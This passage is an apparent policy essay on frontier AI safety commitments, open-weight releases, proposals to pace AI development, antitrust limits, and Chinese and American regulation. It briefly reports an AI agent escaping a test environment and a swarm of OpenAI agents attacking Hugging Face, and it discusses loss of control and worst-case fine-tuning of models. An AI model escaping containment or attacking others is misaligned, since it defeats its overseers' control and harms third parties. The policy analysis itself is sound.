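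Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. The February 2025 version describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good unless all the relevant companies adopt them. Google's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. The argument for collective adoption is reasonable for protections against theft, for example. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and one has poor security, a thief will go to that one. The argument is less persuasive for safeguards against misuse, since even one company's refusals can stop people who have no convenient alternative.

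Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the most, over three versions:

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe, and after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Hold back the model or restrict it | A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
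| February 2026 | No general promise to stop | Rivals' conduct is part of the basic design |

The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures moved to the second list. In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work. According to *Time*, it also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

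Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Its other reasons were that tests had not clearly shown whether models were past the danger thresholds, that the American government had lost interest in safety rules, and that no company could achieve the highest level of security without government help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

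Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The clauses reflect a real problem, since a promise that a company would certainly break in a crisis isn't worth much. But they let the company decide whether a rival's conduct justifies an exception, at the moment when it has most to gain from one. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than a rival also demands very little when the rival's model is open-weight, because users can strip the safeguards from such a model. The main protection in OpenAI's clause is the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and its strength depends on how the company measures the increase.

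### Marginal-risk reasoning and gpt-oss

Marginal-risk reasoning means judging a release by the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. If a criminal can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small businesses of something useful.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests. Because anyone could train the models further, the researchers tried to make them as dangerous as a well-equipped misuser could. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The biology training included access to web browsing, and the hacking training used practice environments for finding and exploiting security flaws.

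The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger in both areas. Compared with open-weight models already available, such as those from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, it slightly increased what was possible in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

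Outside developers' models therefore affected a signatory's decision, though it is hard to know how much. The comparison with o3 tested gpt-oss against OpenAI's own fixed standard, and gpt-oss passed, so OpenAI might have published the weights even if no Chinese model had existed. The comparison with outside models would matter much more for a model that failed the fixed standard.

Comparing models' abilities can also miss other ways a release adds risk. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a good home computer. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but much cheaper to run could still give more people access to a dangerous ability.

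The larger difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that developers accept any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk from existing open models. After *n* releases, each at the limit, the risk has grown by a factor of 1.1^*n*:

| Releases | Risk, with the starting level as 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 2.14 |
| 16 | 4.59 |

Eight releases together more than double the risk, even though each developer can correctly say that it added little. Signatories and outsiders can take turns adding these small increases, each citing the other's last model as the baseline. gpt-oss became part of that baseline on the day it was released, including its small addition in biology.

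Developers could avoid this by comparing each model with a baseline fixed on a certain date, or by agreeing on a shared limit for the total increase. With a fixed baseline and the same 10% limit, releases that followed the rule could never raise the risk above 1.10. But outsiders would not have to follow the rule, and if they pushed the risk to 2, a signatory could be withholding a model that made no difference to anyone's safety. A sensible compromise might be to use the current baseline to decide whether to publish a model and the fixed one to decide when a group of companies should issue a warning.

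### Proposals to slow the frontier

Proposals to slow AI development test the race argument more than any policy clause does, because leading labs would have to give up speed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They said that companies and countries were "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

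The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The request implies that followers abroad would have to take part, but the statement doesn't mention open-weight models. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, one of the signatories, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

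Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was already speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
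3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". But by the delay formula, a year's delay would erase a 5.5-month lead unless followers depended on the leaders for more than half their progress.

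Anthropic has argued that Chinese labs depend heavily on American ones. In its July position on open weights, it held that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but no further. If so, Chinese labs would slow down when American labs did. But GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos on Chrome exploits, which is evidence against relying on such a slowdown for every skill.

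The objection that a slowdown would help China came quickly, including in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei answered it in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants tighter export controls for this purpose. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

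The second essay also outlined a law based on the plan, with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a limit on the pace of the frontier. A law would bind American competitors that refused to sign. It would do little about trailing developers abroad, and the frontier limit might not affect those at home until they reached it. Open-weight models could therefore catch up to just below the limit while the leaders waited there.

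Amodei has denied wanting to ban open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed-model business, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI had signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei favoured mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Leading companies therefore agree more on slowing their own development than on how to treat models that trail theirs.

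In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, proposed the opposite, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold argued that this would slow the race. It could make a lead less profitable, since competitors could copy a new model on its first day. But the law would also remove the time defenders now have before an open model catches up. And because it would exempt models that companies use only internally, the leaders could keep racing in private.

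In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public. A leader has an obvious interest in a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf also noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had both responded favourably, although their companies were behind.

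The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told OpenAI staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, and that agreement might be hard to reach. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

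Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wanted shared rules so that careful labs wouldn't be left behind. The company had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to check compliance. It also doesn't specify what happens to a company that ignores the rules, so in the terms of the 2021 model it is a commitment without a sanction.

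Pachocki had suggested how to measure progress towards a limit. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how well it does:

perplexity = *e*^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a perplexity that no company goes below until it can monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they help competitors.

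Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Altman and Brockman four days later with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together, but he had doubts about using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that companies could easily game it and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

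These objections apply especially to followers. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a perplexity limit would have missed one of the biggest advances by any open-weight model that year. Perplexity is easier to verify for open-weight models, though, because anyone can measure it on a standard text if the developer publishes the base model, while outsiders have to trust a closed developer's figures.

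### Antitrust limits

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A promise between OpenAI and Google not to train better models before a certain date would closely resemble such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

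A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress.

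Courts have reason to be suspicious of joint safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology through an agreement to share it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could abuse an agreement in the same way, for example by putting off an expensive safeguard until all of them were ready to introduce it.

The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or warnings about an attack is fairly safe, because each company still decides when to release its models. A voluntary common standard is somewhat riskier, especially if it excludes smaller competitors. Agreeing to cap models' abilities or to release them on a common date is the riskiest, and a slowdown would require that kind of agreement.

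Pachocki's proposal avoids part of the antitrust problem, since each lab would adopt the limits individually. Companies may lawfully watch a competitor and behave the same way. But if one company announces that it will slow down if the others do, and they respond, a court might infer an agreement. Companies can instead join in asking Congress for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law protects joint lobbying. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments should ultimately make the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

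Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". An exemption that covered any talks about safety would certainly be open to abuse. A narrow one could cover a single agreement for a limited time, with government officials present and the text made public, but it would still leave out developers that didn't want to join. Outsiders weaken an ordinary cartel by selling more when its members cut back. Here they would also be catching up in dangerous abilities.

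### Outsiders or fellow signatories

Outside developers were getting stronger when the policies changed, but the dates only partly support the idea that they caused the changes. Anthropic added its footnote about rivals in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. The best-known open-weight competitor then was Meta, which had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. Google published its clause about two weeks after R1's release, which left very little time for DeepSeek to influence it. OpenAI published its clause almost three months after the release, so DeepSeek could have influenced that one.

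When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, which had both signed the same commitments. Open-weight models were typically some months behind, so Kaplan probably did not mean them when he referred to competitors racing ahead. Even if every outside developer had shut down that winter, Anthropic would still have faced two rivals that could overtake it during a pause.

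Rivalry wasn't the only cause. Anthropic also blamed ambiguous tests and the government's loss of interest, and companies have an incentive to cite competitors when they already want to drop a burdensome promise. Competition doesn't always weaken promises. Gold notes that Altman agreed with Amodei's call for embedded evaluators within hours of it, and there the pressure on OpenAI was to match a stricter rival.

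Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic itself adds to the competitive pressure. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the field and set an example that others copy, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, and that it could set the same example from second place. If he is right, a careful signatory can speed up its fellow signatories more than any outsider does.

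Outsiders probably matter more because they gave OpenAI something to compare gpt-oss with, and because their low prices take business from signatories even when the outsiders' models are weaker. They also limit how long the leaders could wait if they agreed to slow down. Rivalry among signatories better explains why, before the autumn of 2026, the leaders had not agreed to wait even the few months that their lead allowed.

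## How safety practices spread to developers who did not sign

Competition can also spread safety practices to developers that never signed a commitment. These developers may test their models or publish a safety framework because a customer asks for it, a rival did it first, free tools are available, or a law requires it. The rising-standards hypothesis depends on these four routes, which leave developers with very different amounts of choice.

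### The four routes

A buyer can make a safety practice a condition of sale, and a developer that refuses loses the business. Suppose an outside developer sells $200 million of AI services a year and keeps 40% of that as profit, and an independent audit would cost it $5 million a year. If customers with 15% of its sales insist on an audit, refusing would cost $12 million in profit a year, so the developer pays for the audit. If those customers account for only 5% of its sales, refusing would cost $4 million, so the developer refuses.

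Shared tools can lower the cost of safety practices. If free testing software cut the cost of the audit to $3 million, even the smaller group of customers would be worth satisfying. One such shared tool, described by The Next Web, is Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Any developer can add it to their own service. Developers can also share tests. Anthropic used a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench to examine Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, and a Chinese framework from July 2025 recommends the same test.

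Safety practices can spread by imitation, even when no customer requires them. A developer that sees a rival win goodwill with a safety policy can write its own, and can drop it just as easily.

The law leaves developers the least choice about adopting a safety practice, sometimes even without a new statute. Wildeford points out that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Once most developers run a certain test, a developer that skips it could lose a lawsuit over harm the test would have caught, even if it never promised to run it. But someone has to suffer harm and sue first, and it may be hard to prove which developer is responsible for a model that others have modified.

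### Trade and ISO 14001

The best measurements of how standards spread through buyers come from Prakash and Potoski's work on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They asked whether trade lowers environmental standards, as firms in poorer countries compete on cost, or raises them. They followed 108 countries over seven years and found that firms were more likely to adopt the standard when it was already common in their country's main export markets.

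The destination of the exports therefore matters. In an invented example, two countries export the same amount to the same two markets, one where 10% of plants hold the certificate and one where 1% do. A country that sends 80% of its exports to the first market has an average exposure of 8.2%, while a country that sends only 20% there has an exposure of 2.8%. Firms in the first country have much more reason to get certified. A country that sells mainly to undemanding markets can get little pressure from trade.

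The finding is about certificates and does not show whether certified plants behave better. Countries that trade heavily with each other also tend to share investors and consultants, who may spread the standard too, so buyers may not be the only reason it spreads.

The precedent fits AI only in part. A carmaker can ask a foreign supplier for a certificate that both recognise, but AI buyers have no equally familiar proof that a developer tested for dangerous abilities. Buyer pressure is weaker still when a model's weights are open. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that businesses like open models because they can run them locally, retrain them and usually pay less. A business that downloads a model for free has no contract with the developer and few ways to put pressure on it. Buyers therefore probably have more influence over a Chinese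 lab's hosted service than over the weights it publishes.

### From one framework to twelve

Frontier safety frameworks have a short history, and for most steps it is fairly clear why developers acted:

| Date | Step | Copying or compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | Neither; its own choice |
| By May 2024 | OpenAI and Google publish theirs | Copying, with no duty to publish |
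| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at Seoul | A voluntary promise, at governments' invitation |
| February 2025 | Five more companies publish around the Paris summit | Keeping the promise by its deadline |
| July 2025 | The European Union issues its code of practice | An optional way to comply with a binding law |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Compulsion, for large frontier developers |
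| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect | Compulsion, for large developers |

Anthropic wrote its policy with help from METR, which published a general proposal for such policies later the same month. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had such a policy, including Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

More than two years after Anthropic's policy, the practice of publishing a safety framework had spread across continents, but all twelve developers on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments and so had promised to publish one. Ten signed at the summit, and Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic joined later. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty eventual signatories had not published a framework, which leaves exactly the twelve on METR's list.

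METR also compared what the twelve documents contain:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability levels that would make a model dangerous | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

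Companies copied the promises to have safeguards and oversight more often than the promises to stop. Protecting weights is expensive, but nearly all companies promise it, probably because it also protects their own property. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, may have been selective in the same way.

The count also predates February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop. A company that copied Anthropic's earlier policy may now have a stricter written policy than Anthropic does.

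### From practice to law

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model passes one. These are the core elements of the voluntary policies, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that those policies informed the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

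New York's law has nearly the same text as California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million in New York, while California's maximum is $1 million. The European code is formally voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who decline to sign it must show in some other way that they meet the underlying law. The code also calls for at least one measurable danger level that the developer's model has not yet reached, which many company policies do not include.

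California's law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer choose its own thresholds. A developer that did not sign the Seoul commitments but is covered by the law could therefore comply by copying and following the weakest framework already published. The law makes it a legal duty for developers to follow their frameworks, while the Seoul commitments relied on conscience and publicity.

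Wildeford regards this path from company policy to joint promise to statute as normal. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before American regulators wrote them into rules, and legislators know that a rule can work if companies already follow it. Wildeford also worried that AI would move too fast for this process. California's governor signed SB 53 two years after Anthropic published its policy. That was much faster than aviation, which took decades, but open-weight models need only a few months to match closed ones.

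### Promises in China

The clearest case of developers making similar promises without signing the Seoul commitments is in China. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Only one of them, Zhipu.ai, had also signed the Seoul commitments, although the Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit.

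Singer (2025) showed in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul ones. Both groups of signatories promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thought the Seoul text had probably directly inspired the Chinese one.

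The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul text on protecting data and infrastructure, and it has a line on safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul text centres on danger thresholds and what a company must do when a model reaches them. Singer suggests that Chinese officials, who wanted to look friendly to AI after a harsh crackdown on technology companies, may have found such red lines too restrictive. The promise to stop was therefore the part least reflected in the Chinese text, and Western companies also copied it less readily than other elements.

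It is hard to say how voluntary the Chinese promises were. The industry alliance behind them takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The alliance had drawn up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably expect the text to become law and want good relations with the people who would write that law.

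The promises became stronger in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, an updated version called on signatories to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

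Developers' conduct changed much less. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk test results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not release the results. MiniMax and 01.ai eventually joined Zhipu.ai in signing the Seoul commitments, but none of the three had published a framework.

### Z.ai between June and August 2026

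Zhipu.ai had signed both texts. In June 2026 the company, by then called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, and the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. Chinese rules did not clearly require a framework or refusals. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford thinks these rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

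In July, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness, not barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) notes that Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent.

In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release, and took the delay as a sign that Chinese risk management was maturing. Concordia AI works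 closely with Z.ai, so the researcher may be inclined to view the company favorably, but the delay itself is documented.

Z.ai's delay was a small but real change in practice, because it required the company to give something up, unlike publishing a document. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's limits ended after two weeks, and Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights afterwards.

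According to Blanco, the licence for GLM-5.3 also requires a company to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The rule covers the giant cloud companies, which already watch for abuse, and exempts the small hosts that a criminal would be more likely to choose. It looks at least as useful for bargaining with large competitors as for preventing misuse.

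### A framework for open weights

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the second version of the Shanghai framework and examines which of that version's protections still work after a developer has published the weights.

Many safety practices do not spread to developers who did not sign, because the practices assume that the developer controls access. For models of intermediate risk, the Shanghai framework relies on checking customers' identities, restricting requests and answers, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses all three controls. Tse and colleagues therefore propose that websites that distribute or host models check and monitor users, and that developers do more before release,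 when they can still change the model.

Some researchers consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, though a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. Methods that try to make a trained model forget it are much weaker. Researchers have undone some of the best of these methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

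The argument about thresholds follows from the same loss of control. Tse and colleagues weigh the setting where people use a model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the damage. Publishing the weights makes the setting less predictable and gives every kind of attacker access, including unskilled ones who download a copy that someone else has stripped of its safeguards. A developer should therefore judge an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after further training, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model.

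The framework contains no numbers, but an invented example illustrates its reasoning. Suppose a filter on a closed service stops nine in ten dangerous requests, and users of a downloaded open model switch the filter off. With the same ability and number of attempts, the open model causes ten times the harm. To keep the harm equal, the developer would have to set the open model's threshold at a level of ability that causes a tenth as much harm per attempt.

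A release falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided the risk is acceptable even with the safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining protection comes from defences elsewhere in society.

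These rules leave developers a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues want developers to set thresholds by an overall judgement of the four factors, and they accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also recommend lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 could therefore get lighter measures in a year or two just because closed models had improved. The Seoul definition of frontier AI has the same weakness. Tse and colleagues do recognise that small increases in risk add up over many releases, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

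The framework covers misuse and accidents. It leaves out systemic risks to society and the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. The omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. A developer can switch off a closed model that starts behaving dangerously on its own, but nobody can recall an open one. There may well be no evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely, but their own premise implies that it would be harder to contain.

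### Whether Z.ai has bound itself

Z.ai employees helped write the framework, but its recommendations are for developers in general, and it contains no pledge by the company to follow them. At Seoul, Z.ai promised to publish thresholds for its own models and keep within them. A guide for the whole industry doesn't obviously fulfil that promise.

The framework holds up the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example. Set against the framework's other recommendations, the release looks more mixed:

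| What the framework recommends | What happened with GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Release in stages where there is serious risk | Selected partners first, full weights after two weeks |
| Test the worst that attackers could do after further training | Z.ai published scores on two hacking tests, which don't measure this |
| Keep dangerous material out of the training data | Z.ai trained the model to get better at finding security flaws |
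| Build safeguards that survive further training | Outsiders could remove them for about $1,200 |
| Have hosting companies check their users | The licence requires a review of only the largest hosts |

None of this is a breach, because the release came three months before the framework. Some of it is also defensible, since skill at finding flaws helps defenders and is hard to separate from skill at attacking. But outsiders can use the table to tell whether the framework changes anything. If Z.ai publishes results from worst-case tests and states a zone for its next major model, it will have put the framework into practice.

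### Why the promises converged

The best explanation for the wording of the Chinese commitments is that the Chinese companies imitated the leading labs. Companies in different countries don't write identical sentences independently, and the Chinese text came seven months after the Seoul commitments. Singer notes that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international version, so that the idea has Chinese roots.

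Chinese regulation explains why so many companies signed, and perhaps some of their testing. Since August 2023 the law has required providers of public chatbots and similar services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This requirement began a month before Anthropic published the first framework, so a Chinese company that promised to test its models was partly promising to obey existing law. Regulation explains tests of weapons or hacking ability less well, because the required assessments deal mostly with content, discrimination and individual rights. Official guidance mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

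The November framework clearly draws on shared science. Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and the British institute's work on open models. They thank Stephen Casper, a leading Western researcher on open-weight risks, for comments, and they held a workshop in Shanghai with the American nonprofit FAR.AI. People who read the same papers and use the same tests tend to write similar documents, even under different regulators.

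The argument that foreign customers push Chinese labs to adopt safety practices rests mostly on an analogy with ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Chinese labs have foreign users, and the European rules apply to the most capable open models as well as closed ones. But there is no documented case of a foreign buyer making a Chinese lab adopt a safety framework. If buyers were the main force, the labs with the most paying customers abroad would probably adopt safety practices first, and would improve the safety of their hosted services before that of their downloadable models.

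None of this fully explains why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, the one step that required a sacrifice. Anthropic's example was four months old, and the reports that Beijing might restrict open models were a month old. Moonshot had faced both in July, when it announced Kimi K3 and promised the weights within eleven days. If the Concordia AI researcher is right, Moonshot gave no public safety reason for the wait. Z.ai may have become more careful mainly because it had built a more dangerous model. In tests, Kimi K3 never achieved a full takeover of Chrome, while GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for it.

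## Ways to bind developers outside the commitments

Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but it could publish its next model the day training finishes. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed ways to make developers take care. Some put pressure on the developers themselves, and others on their home countries or on the companies that distribute their models to users.

### Testing every sufficiently capable model

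Dario Amodei proposed the broadest rule in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic on open weights. It would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through safety tests before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks and whether it had serious alignment problems, meaning it might act against its operators' wishes. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A developer couldn't avoid the tests by declining to sign a commitment or publishing its weights.

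Which developers a testing threshold covers depends largely on whether it stays fixed. If lawmakers set it at the hacking ability that Mythos had in April 2026 and left it there, every later model that reached that level would need a test, including an open-weight model that arrived a year behind the leaders. The Seoul commitments would exempt the same model because it would not be at the frontier.

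The test would be harder for an open-weight developer to pass. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a stronger filter and try again. A sensible test of an open model would leave out filters and include further training of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. The developer could then pass only by changing what the model had learned. Amodei wants the law to rely on testing rather than assume that open models are more dangerous. Testing would at least let a developer with a better way of removing dangerous knowledge show that it works.

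Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. The common interest is weaker for hacking, which governments practise themselves. Without China's agreement, an American law could keep a Chinese lab from selling an untested model to American customers, but the lab could still publish the model's weights on a website in China.

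A bill in the House of Representatives would put part of this into American law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also replace differing state laws with a national standard. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. A month later, one congressman was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill's outside reviews that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure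 that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill's duties vary with the size of the developer, and one of its sponsors said it would cover only a handful of companies. Regulators can measure a company's size more easily than a model's abilities, but size is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A small lab that builds on someone else's published weights could produce a very capable model and still face lighter duties.

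### The American review before release

The Trump administration's review of new models left out those with open weights. The review is voluntary and follows an executive order that the president signed on 2 June 2026. On 4 August officials went through the review's text with staff from the leading companies, but they did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the text defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. A company submits a model for 30 days before release. During that time it limits its employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.

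*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who described the same exemption for open models. But according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told the industry at the same meeting that they might extend the review to open models.

A week later the Chinese news site Phoenix summarised a *WIRED* article in which a White House official expected the review to cover open models within months, once they matched the abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 (凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026)). Officials worried that if only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to develop them. They also recognised that a 30-day test could slow developers down.

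Nobody outside the government could easily tell whether the extension happened. On 9 September, Axios' second *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had no firm definition of a covered model. The framework's text was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown.

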